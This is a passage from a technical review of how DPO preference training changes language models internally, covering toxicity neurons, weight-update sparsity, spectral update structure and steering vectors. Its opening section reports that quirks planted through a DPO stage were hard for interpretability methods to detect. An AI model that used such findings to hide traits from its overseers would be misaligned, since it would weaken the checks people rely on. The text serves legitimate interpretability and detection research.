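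The most relevant recipe resembles real preference training. It repeats the DPO stage of OLMo 2, with some of the data altered to favour the quirk. The preference labels in that stage come largely from a language-model judge. The resulting models were among the hardest to read. One method, which uses a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (an activation oracle), led to the right quirk about 11% of the time for these models, against an average of 41% for all the trained models. The ranking of the other recipes varied with the quirk, the base model and the method.

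The pretraining-data remedy didn't work reliably either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. Most of these mixtures used chat data instead of pretraining text, so not all of them are a fair test of the original proposal. But the models trained on documents did use web text, and *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) later measured the traces in the two document-trained baking models. About 25% of the words recovered from the activation difference were relevant to the training in the mixed version, compared with 23% in the unmixed one. The remedy's effect seems to depend on the model and the training recipe, but nobody has yet explained how.

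Wang and colleagues also compared the 9 DPO models and the 10 SFT models built on OLMo 2. The DPO models kept more of their general ability and were easier to read with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which words score highest. After adjustment for the quirk, a randomly chosen DPO model had a 0.96 probability of being easier to read than a randomly chosen SFT model.

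This result and the finding that quirks built into OLMo's DPO stage are hard to detect come from different measurements, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found the DPO advantage when they applied the lens to the finished model alone, while Szablewski and colleagues based their main results on the difference between two checkpoints. Most of the DPO models in the comparison also came from separate, narrow DPO training after the normal stages, and only three had the quirk built into the original stage. Because both papers examined the same small models, the second is a reanalysis and not an independent replication. Neither supports a general rule that DPO makes internal changes easier or harder to find, but they do suggest that a preference-trained trait may be present even when a diffing method finds no trace of it.

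## Does training against toxic text remove the capacity for it?

Researchers have traced the drop in toxic text (insults, obscenities and threats) through the network more closely than any other effect of preference training. A model trained on web pages writes some toxic text, and DPO makes it much rarer. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They concluded that the components that produce toxic text remain after training, but the network stops activating them. Later work supports the finding that the components remain, but shows that deactivating them explains only a small part of the drop.

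### Finding the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They applied DPO without an SFT stage, so comparing the network before and after training isolates the effect of DPO.

They first ran the network on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment's tokens, and fitted a linear probe to 90% of the comments. The probe classified 94% of the rest correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most comments are non-toxic. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a similar probe on comments from the same source. About 90% of theirs were non-toxic, so a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored about 90%.

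Lee and colleagues then ranked all 98,304 MLP value vectors by cosine similarity with the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 the opposite direction) and kept the top 128. Multiplying a value vector by the network's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words. Another promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Different vectors seem to cover different kinds of toxicity.

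To test whether these directions affect the output, the researchers gave the network 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic continuations. As the network generated text, they subtracted a scaled copy of one vector from the last layer's residual stream. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the results from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.453 without intervention. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting the swear-word vector instead lowered it to 0.305. The directions therefore influence word choice, but because the subtraction happens at the very end of the network, the test doesn't show that the 128 neurons normally make the text toxic.

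### What DPO changed

The researchers built the training pairs without having a person or AI judge compare the answers. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. For the chosen continuation, GPT-2 generated text by taking the most probable token at each step. For the rejected one, the researchers used PPLM, a technique that nudges a network's activations towards a target, in this case the toxicity probe, as it generates text.

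This design probably affects the result in two ways. The chosen text is what GPT-2 would have written anyway, so the pairs teach it little except what to avoid. The rejected text comes from the same probe that picked out the toxic vectors, so the training may favour changes along the direction that the researchers later examined. They built 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000 (the published version says 6,700).

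DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The subtraction test raised it by about the same amount, because the researchers had chosen the size of the subtracted vectors to match DPO's perplexity. Given the prompt "Holy", the original network continued with a swear word and the trained one with "cow, this is a great book!" But swear words are still among the trained network's candidates for the next word. On the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original network's most likely next word fell to third place, behind "work" and "art". This fits the tilt formula, in which a low reward shrinks an answer's probability but never makes it zero.

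Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter matrix and vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training. But the toxic neurons' average activations dropped on the same 1,199 prompts.

To explain this, Lee and colleagues compared the residual stream in the two networks just before the MLP layer that contains the swear-word vector. The difference, which they call an offset, was similar from prompt to prompt. The offset moves the stream out of the region that matches the toxic keys, so the stream no longer triggers the vectors, although they are still in the network.

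### A neuron pushed below its threshold

Suppose that a toxic neuron's key $k$ has length 1 and that its match with the residual stream is $x\cdot k = 0.8$. GPT-2 converts matches into coefficients with a function called GeLU, a smoothed version of the rule that turns negative numbers into zero:

$$f(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Since $f(0.8)$ is about 0.63, the layer adds 0.63 times the toxic value vector to the stream. If the offset lowers the match by 1, to −0.2, the coefficient becomes $f(-0.2)$, or about −0.08. The layer now subtracts a little of the toxic vector instead of adding a lot of it, although neither the key nor the value vector has changed.

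An offset of this size can come from very small changes in the weights. GeLU gives inactive neurons a small negative coefficient where a strict threshold would give them zero. 10,000 neurons in earlier layers might each have a coefficient of −0.1 and a value vector of length 1. If training moved each value vector by 0.001 *towards* the toxic key, each neuron would change the match by −0.1 × 0.001 = −0.0001, and together they would change it by −1, which is the whole offset. Each value vector would still have a cosine similarity above 0.999999 with its old version. GPT-2 medium has 77,824 neurons below layer 19, more than seven times the number in this example.

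The negative coefficients also explain a result that surprised the researchers. Most value vectors in the layers just below layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. Because these neurons are usually inactive, their coefficients are negative and reverse the effect of the changes, which therefore shift the residual stream in the direction of the offset.

The published version of the paper adds a larger model, Llama2-7b, and finds a different route. In Llama's MLP layers, a neuron's coefficient is the product of two terms:

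$$m = f(k\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x).$$

The term $f(k\cdot x)$ acts as a gate, because the neuron outputs almost nothing when it is close to zero. According to Lee and colleagues, DPO uses these gates to turn off the toxic vectors. The gates are part of the architecture, so training doesn't have to create them. In both models, the old parts remain, but their input or gate changes.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because the training objective penalises drift from the original network. However, the training settings alone would have kept the changes small. The learning rate was one millionth, and 6,700 pairs in batches of four make about 1,700 steps. With the optimiser they used, a typical weight could move by only about 0.002, even if every step moved it in the same direction. The weights would therefore have stayed nearly unchanged whatever the network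 learned, so the high cosine similarities show that the toxic vectors survived but are little evidence of how the network avoids toxic text.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

If DPO works by suppressing the toxic neurons, suppressing them directly should have about the same effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this on four base models. The team included Andrew Lee, who led the first study. They trained each model with DPO on the same machine-generated pairs and picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to that model's toxicity probe. Then, in the original model, they fixed those neurons at their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else.

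The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with the scores above. The last column refers to a larger set of neurons, explained below.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's drop | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
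| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

Even in GPT-2, the model used for the original claim, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the drop. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the figure at 31.8%. Under a stricter definition, a neuron counts as toxic only if a toxic word is among the ten words it promotes most. The share is then 19.7% in GPT-2 and under 2% in the other three models.

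A separate group, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), found much the same without using DPO. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, they suppressed the toxic vectors in the original GPT-2 medium, and the toxicity score fell by less than 0.08. Suppressing more vectors didn't lower the score further and sometimes raised it again. They argue that toxicity comes from the summed output of the MLP layers shifting in a toxic direction, and that the remaining neurons can produce this shift without the most toxic ones.

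The study by Li and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They trained several multilingual models on Lee's English pairs, and toxicity fell in all 17 languages they tested. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They identified 36 toxic neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on English prompts. These neurons were also active in many of the other languages before DPO, and were less active in all of them afterward. Lowering their activations by hand cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

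That is a very large effect for 36 neurons, but the two studies intervened differently. Li and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from each activation, which can push a coefficient far enough below zero that the network starts subtracting the toxic vector, much as in Lee's subtraction test. Yang and colleagues set the neurons to the levels that DPO produced. The two results are compatible if toxic neurons can control toxicity but DPO doesn't change them enough to do so.

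The transfer between languages is also good evidence that DPO works through mechanisms the network already had, because English pairs could hardly teach a network which Korean words are insulting. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose sentences mGPT represents more like their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73.

### Where the rest of the drop comes from

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds in the toxic direction. This is its coefficient times the component of its value vector along the probe, $m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, where $w$ is the probe scaled to length 1. After DPO, this quantity fell in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose in the others. The overall drop in toxicity is the net effect of these opposing changes.

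They sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before training:

- **Towards toxicity, positive coefficient.** These neurons add toxicity, and DPO lowers their coefficients. They are the only kind that the original explanation covers.
- **Towards toxicity, negative coefficient.** These neurons already subtract a little toxicity, and DPO makes them subtract more.
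- **Away from toxicity, positive coefficient.** These neurons push against toxicity, and DPO makes them push harder.
- **Away from toxicity, negative coefficient.** These neurons add toxicity because the two minus signs cancel. If $v_i\cdot w$ is −0.5 and the coefficient is −0.10, the neuron writes +0.05 in the toxic direction. Raising the coefficient to −0.06 cuts that to +0.03.

The last group is the largest in GPT-2. It makes up 51% of the neurons whose contribution fell, while the first group makes up 7%. This is because about 87% of GPT-2's neurons have negative coefficients on average. In the three larger models about half do, and the groups are closer in size.

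Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original models one after another. In GPT-2, the first group alone lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.407, about 41% of DPO's drop, and adding the last group lowered it to 0.216, almost all of the drop. In Llama, these two groups together produced only 12% of the drop, and it took all four to reach 85%. In GPT-2 and Mistral, the four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO moved the wrong way. The patch also made the text slightly worse, as measured by its overlap with real Wikipedia sentences.

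The four groups cover every combination of two signs, so any neuron whose contribution fell must belong to one of them. Patching all four therefore copies every helpful change and leaves out every harmful one, which should reduce toxicity. It is more informative that the effect is spread over so many neurons, with 57,501 in the four groups in GPT-2 and about 239,000 in Llama.

The grouping also relies on toxicity being a single direction. When the researchers split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions (roughly swearing, milder insults and sexual terms), about 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. Whether a neuron with such a vector counts as toxic depends on the kind of toxicity.

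DPO also doesn't seem to single out toxic neurons. In all four models, the correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the probe was below 0.005. In GPT-2 small, however, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found that the neurons that changed most were those most closely aligned with the toxic direction or most directly opposed to it. They measured the size of the change regardless of its sign, so the two findings can both hold if neurons at the two extremes change more than others, but about as often up as down.

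In a final experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether small, widespread changes are enough by themselves. Without any training, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raising the others. The toxicity score fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, compared with 0.210 and 0.241 after DPO. In Gemma and Mistral, it fell further than with DPO. This edit is much more orderly than the changes DPO makes, so the experiment shows that tiny shifts can produce the whole effect, but not that DPO works this way.

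These results mainly weaken the last step of Lee and colleagues' account, in which small changes in many layers create an offset, the offset suppresses the toxic neurons, and their lower activity makes the text less toxic. The evidence for the offset still holds, and the offset could reduce toxicity without suppressing those neurons. If it persists in the residual stream up to the last layer and points away from toxicity, it can lower the scores of toxic words directly at the output. Lee's own subtraction test worked this way, and it achieved most of DPO's reduction in toxicity with the toxic neurons still firing. Some later researchers go further and model DPO's whole effect as one constant shift.

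### What "bypassed, not removed" establishes

After DPO, the value vectors that promote toxic words remain in the network almost unchanged. Yang et al. confirmed this in three newer models, using a learning rate ten times as high. Lee et al. and Sepahvand et al. also found that the suppressed behaviour can return.

Duan and colleagues suppressed these vectors in the original network and still got toxic text, so deleting them wouldn't have removed the capacity either. Later evidence also points to slight shifts in a very large number of places, rather than the detour around one known place that the word *bypassed* suggests. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) adapts an existing method for erasing dangerous knowledge to toxicity, reports poor results, and attributes them to toxicity being spread across layers.

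Training on preference pairs does not always lead to bypassing. Sepahvand and colleagues used the same kind of pairs with a different objective. They trained a small classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic text by its last-layer activations, and trained the language model to make the two indistinguishable while keeping its predictions on the non-toxic text the same. In GPT-2 small, the resulting changes were larger than DPO's and concentrated in the later layers, at the toxic words, while DPO's were spread over more words and layers. On the toxic half of the pairs, the score was 0.096 with the new objective and 0.151 with DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so it does not reward a network for erasing what it represents.

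It is less certain that DPO preserves a model's *representation* of toxicity than that it preserves the weights that produce toxicity. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO on pairs of its own answers, ranked by an automated toxicity classifier. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11%. They then measured how often a probe scored a toxic answer higher than a non-toxic one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 87% for probes fitted before training and 77% for new probes fitted afterwards. Taken at face value, this means that DPO made toxicity harder to read from the activations.

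Probes fitted after training should do at least as well as those fitted before it, because the fitting procedure could always have arrived at the old probe. The new probes did worse, which suggests they had too little data, perhaps because the trained model wrote so few toxic answers. Wehner and Fritz ran the experiment with only one random seed and describe their results as noisy. When they used a probe instead of the text classifier to choose the preferred answers, newly fitted probes still reached 93% to 99%. Some versions of DPO may change how a network represents toxicity, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

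All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained to avoid one kind of output, with labels from probes, classifiers or the way the researchers generated the text. Toxicity is also unusually easy to target because a short list of words identifies much of it. Human preferences between two helpful answers rarely depend on particular words, and none of these experiments tested whether DPO handles such preferences the same way.

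## How simple is the change?

In the toxicity experiments, DPO made tiny changes to a very large number of weights and neurons. Other researchers describe simpler effects of preference training. Some report that most weights don't change at all. Others find that a few directions in the weight update produce most of the change in behaviour, or that DPO adds nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt. This last finding would matter most if it described the whole change, because a network that only gained a constant vector could not have gained a new circuit.

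### Do most weights stay the same?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In Tülu 3, whose preference labels came from GPT-4o, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Across all models and training methods in the main comparison, the unchanged share ranged from 68.5% to 96%. SFT typically left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

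About 1.5 billion weights changed in the 8-billion-parameter model, a small share of the network but still a large number. They were spread fairly evenly over all the layers except the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and hardly changed.

The researchers then repeated a DPO run but updated only the weights that had changed in the first run. The second network scored slightly better on average than the first (41.9 against 40.3 on five reasoning and knowledge tests), and 94% of its weights matched the first network's. All of them matched under a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but this adds little evidence. At the low learning rates typical of DPO, many weights may never move that far, so even the network before DPO might match on most of them.

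They also compared two DPO runs with different random seeds. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They took this as a sign that the pretrained network contains a partly reusable subnetwork for this kind of training.

### Rounding and the optimiser

Much of this pattern comes from rounding. Developers usually run these networks in bfloat16 (BF16), a number format with two or three significant decimal digits. The gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers grow with the size of the number, so a weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its BF16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000003, this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change its BF16 value, and steps in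 opposite directions cancel out.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect while training five models on maths problems with reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, the signal used to update them, but about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an update.

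Both of those studies rewarded correct answers and used no preference labels. The most direct evidence for preference training comes from *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026). Altaf ran DPO on a small Qwen2.5 model with 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the set labelled by a language model. With the weights kept in 32-bit precision, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. In an earlier round of fine-tuning that kept the weights in BF16, between 77% and 98% never changed.

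The released models are still sparse in the sense that four-fifths of the Tülu 3 DPO model's weights, when it runs in BF16, are practically the same as before DPO. But the reason may be rounding, which is much less interesting than a preference signal that concerns only a fifth of the network. Rounding may also explain why freezing the unchanged weights did no harm, since it would have kept most of them in place anyway.

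Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is superficial but argue that precision alone doesn't explain it. They checked whether the BF16 values had changed, because a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is too strict for some weights and too loose for others. Across released models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and code, between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same. When they raised the learning rate in their own training, most of the sparsity disappeared. But many of the same weights changed in five models trained from the same network on different data and with different algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained network biases the updates towards certain regions.

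Rounding could produce some of that overlap too. Small weights need only a small update to reach the next BF16 value, and all five runs began with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues also rotated parts of the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, and the overlap disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights directs the updates. However, a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the experiment doesn't rule out the rounding explanation.

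The share of weights that change also depends on the optimiser. In a later paper, *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared two optimisers for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems. About 9% of the weights changed with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and about 0.01% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The average test scores were 55.6 with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even a weight with a very small gradient gets a step of ordinary size. SGD doesn't do this, and the researchers suspect that rounding erases most of its smallest steps.

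This is the best evidence that changing very few weights can be enough, although the training used correct answers rather than preferences. It also shows that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because two networks with nearly the same scores differed in that number by a factor of several hundred.

Mukherjee and colleagues originally proposed another cause, that a network needs little adjustment when it trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. DPO changed over 90% of the weights in Zephyr-7B-beta, which they say had not first been trained with SFT on the same data. By contrast, removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run changed the sparsity by only one percentage point. The kind of text may well matter, but released models also differ in learning rate and length of training, and both affect how many weights reach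 the next BF16 value.

### Strong and weak directions

A change can involve every weight and still be simple in another way. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix after training and the same matrix before it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this difference as a sum,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term measures how far an input points along $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of $u_i$ to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the term's strength, and the rank is the number of non-zero terms. A rank-1 update might change every number in the matrix, but its effect depends on only one direction in the input and changes the output along only one direction.

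Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO updates in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank. The change could still be simple, because a very weak direction adds as much to the rank as a very strong one. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, so its rank is 101. Researchers often call the sum of the squared singular values the energy, which here is 100 + 100 = 200. The strongest direction holds half of the energy, though it takes 81 directions to reach 90%. The stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, is only 2.

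Altaf compared several such measures with their values for random matrices of the same shape. In the small Qwen model, the DPO update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that held most of the energy. Its strongest direction held 5.8% of the energy, against 0.6% for a random matrix, and its stable rank was 5.3% of the maximum, against 43.6%. The share of directions with a singular value of at least 1% of the largest was much closer to that of a random matrix, at 96.6% against 99.6%.

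A few strong directions in the update are not evidence that a network has learned preferences. Altaf trained a second network as a control, using the same pairs but swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the network trained on the real labels favoured the chosen answer 65% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. Yet their updates had the same size and almost the same shape, with stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on text with scrambled word order gave an even more concentrated update.

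The labels did affect the direction of the update. Two DPO runs with real labels and different seeds had updates with a cosine similarity of 0.084, compared with 0.001 between the second run and the control. Some of the similarity between the real runs may come from the 16% of training pairs they shared, and Altaf trained only one control. A similarity of 0.084 is still low, so most of what a single DPO run does to the weights seems to be specific to that run, as in the earlier comparison of repeated runs.

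Altaf also measured a real preference stage, the step from SFT to DPO in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The DPO update was less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, while the SFT update was 9.8%. In the released BF16 checkpoints, 39% of the weights were identical before and after DPO, and only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than any produced by simulated rounding error. The DPO update's stable rank was very low, but Altaf draws no conclusion from this because so much of the measured update may be rounding error.

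### Loading the strongest directions alone

*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits DPO updates into strong and weak directions and loads each part into the original network separately, because measuring an update doesn't show what its parts do.

The researchers trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a separate update for each matrix as the product of two narrow matrices. The update could have at most 64 directions, so its rank was low by design. The researchers call the strongest 16 directions the head and the other 48 the tail. In all 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data they tracked, some with synthetic preferences and some with preferences derived from benchmarks, a few directions grew much stronger than the rest during training. In a small Qwen model, the largest singular value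 rose from about 0.0014 to 0.0170. But a measure of how many directions the update effectively used fell only from 43.6 to 42.0 out of 64, so the tail remained substantial.

The test of the two parts used two networks, trained with DPO on synthetic tasks whose answers a program could check. The "direct" run used mainly short tasks, such as extracting information. The "deliberate" run used more multi-step tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two ways of wording each task. "New" tasks required skills beyond those the run had emphasised, and "trap" tasks were meant to catch shortcuts and overcomplicated solutions.

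| Update loaded | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct run, whole update | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct run, head only | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct run, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate run, whole update | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Deliberate run, head only | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Deliberate run, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

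The tail by itself barely changed the scores, while the head changed them a great deal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the main visible effect of preference training. This is true if "effect" means any departure from the original network, but the head often moved the scores away from those of the fully trained network. In both runs, the original network's scores were closer on average to the fully trained network's than the head's were. The average gap in the direct run was 10.2 percentage points for the original network and 20.5 for the head. In the deliberate run, the gaps were 11.1 and 12.5 points.

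The tail also matters far more than its solo results suggest. Adding it to the direct run's head raised accuracy on familiar tasks from under 1% to almost 23%. The weights of the two parts add up exactly, but their effects on behaviour don't, possibly because the head pushes the network too far in some respect and the tail corrects it. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because a network that solved the task but left out the fixed marker required before its answer would score zero.

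Swapping heads and tails between the runs gave similar results. A network with the deliberate run's head and the direct run's tail behaved much like the deliberate head alone, with an average difference of 3.2 points. The reverse combination was within 3.4 points of the direct head alone. So the head determined which run each mixture resembled. Neither mixture came close to a fully trained network, so a tail seems to be useful only with the head it trained alongside.

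In another experiment, the researchers cut the update back to its 16 strongest directions after every training step. In the direct run, accuracy on familiar tasks rose from 13.9% to only 16.3%, compared with 27.8% under normal training, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 6.8% to 1%. The deliberate run showed the same pattern. The strongest directions at the end of training were therefore not enough for the network to learn with.

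Sixteen directions may still be enough. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA with a single direction per matrix can match full training in reinforcement learning. The procedure may explain the difference, because a useful new direction starts out weak and a cut after every step can remove it before it grows. The opposite condition, which removed the 16 strongest directions after every step, left the scores identical to the original network's to four decimal places. Those cuts probably erased nearly everything training added, so the result is little evidence about whether a network can learn through weak directions.

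Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head forms because many preference pairs push in the same direction, while the effects of rarer or conflicting pairs end up in the tail. Training suffered when they matched prompts with answer pairs from other prompts, but they didn't measure the effect on the singular values. Altaf's control makes this explanation less likely, at least for full fine-tuning, because the strong directions appeared just as clearly when half the labels were swapped.

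### A constant vector in the activations

A complicated update to the weights can still have a simple effect on the activations. If $m$ is the average input to a matrix, the update changes the output for an input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = \Delta W m + \Delta W(x-m).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If inputs vary little around their average in the directions that the update responds to, it dominates and the update acts like a constant vector, even if the update has many directions. The toxicity offset in GPT-2, which was similar across prompts, may be an example.

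The argument that DPO works this way in general starts from the last step of the network's calculation. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, which is the residual stream after the last layer and the last rescaling. The output matrix contains a vector $e_t$ for each possible next token $t$, and the token's score is $h\cdot e_t$. The network turns the scores into probabilities with

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{h\cdot e_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{h\cdot e_s}}.$$

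The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare token $a$ with token $b$:

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = h\cdot e_a - h\cdot e_b = h\cdot(e_a-e_b).$$

The log-odds between two possible next tokens, $a$ and $b$, are a linear function of the final hidden state $h$. Adding a vector $\alpha d$ to $h$ changes them by $\alpha\, d\cdot(e_a-e_b)$ for any prompt, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors.

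In the first section's example, a network answers politely 20% of the time and curtly 80%. If the two answers differ in their first word, $\alpha$ is 4, and $d\cdot(e_a-e_b)$ is 0.5, the shift adds 2 to the log-odds of the polite first word. This raises the log-odds from −1.39 to 0.61 and the probability from 20% to 65%, the same change that the tilt formula gave. The same shift would raise a probability of 1% to about 7%, and a probability of 90% to about 98.5%.

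Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in a paper called *D-STEER*, use this linear relationship to argue that DPO mainly teaches a network one steering vector. If the chosen answer begins with $a$ and the rejected one with $b$, the DPO loss pushes the hidden state along $e_a-e_b$. They approximate the result as

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d,$$

where $h_0$ is the state before training and $d$ is the same for all prompts.

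The derivation doesn't fully establish this formula. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which cites it as the starting point for its own method, points out two gaps. First, the direction $e_a-e_b$ depends on the two tokens. One pair may favour "Sorry" over "Sure" and the next "Certainly" over "Well", and the algebra doesn't require those differences to be parallel. Second, the relationship is exact only at the position where the two answers first diverge. After that, the network is continuing two different texts, so it has two different hidden states and the sums no longer cancel. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether one direction is enough.

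### How constant is the shift?

Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two sets of human preferences, OpenAssistant's conversations and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Theirs is one of the few studies here that used human labels. They ran the original and fine-tuned networks on held-out prompts, subtracted the original final hidden state from the fine-tuned one, and averaged the differences to get a vector $v^\star$. The shifts for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$. In an SVD of all the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. The pattern was clearest in the upper layers, from about layer 22.

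They also subtracted $v^\star$ from the trained network's hidden states. The network's preference accuracy and safety scores fell steadily as they subtracted more, and at about the full length of $v^\star$ its behaviour was close to the original network's. This is good evidence that the average shift matters for behaviour. In the reverse test, they improved the original network by adding the difference between the output vectors of preferred and rejected tokens, rather than $v^\star$. This test supports the theory less, because adding $e_a-e_b$ to the final state raises the score of token $a$ relative to token $b$ by definition.

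A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 also means that between 8% and 15% of each shift's squared length points in other directions, so the change may be more than a constant. Any prompt-specific changes would be in this remainder, and the weak directions in the LoRA experiment showed that a small remainder can have large effects. The average shift may also reflect fine-tuning in general. A control like Altaf's, with half the labels swapped, would show how much of the common direction comes from the preferences.

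The paper's formula for the measured shifts is $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$, which is less simple than a constant vector because its size depends on the prompt, although its direction is fixed. If $\alpha(x)$ is large for dangerous requests and close to zero for harmless ones, the network needs some way to tell them apart. The computation that sets the shift's size might therefore not be simple, even though the shift itself is.

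Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches networks how to behave but not what to believe. Their experiments measured hidden states and the quality and safety of answers. They didn't test whether training changed what the network represents as true, so they don't establish the claim about belief.

### What a constant shift cannot do

A constant vector added to the final hidden state only changes each token's score by a fixed amount. Suppose a network begins its answer with a refusal for 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A shift that adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing raises the refusal rate to about 83% for harmful requests, but also to about 28% for harmless ones. No constant shift at this point can make the network refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so if DPO does both, it must have changed something else.

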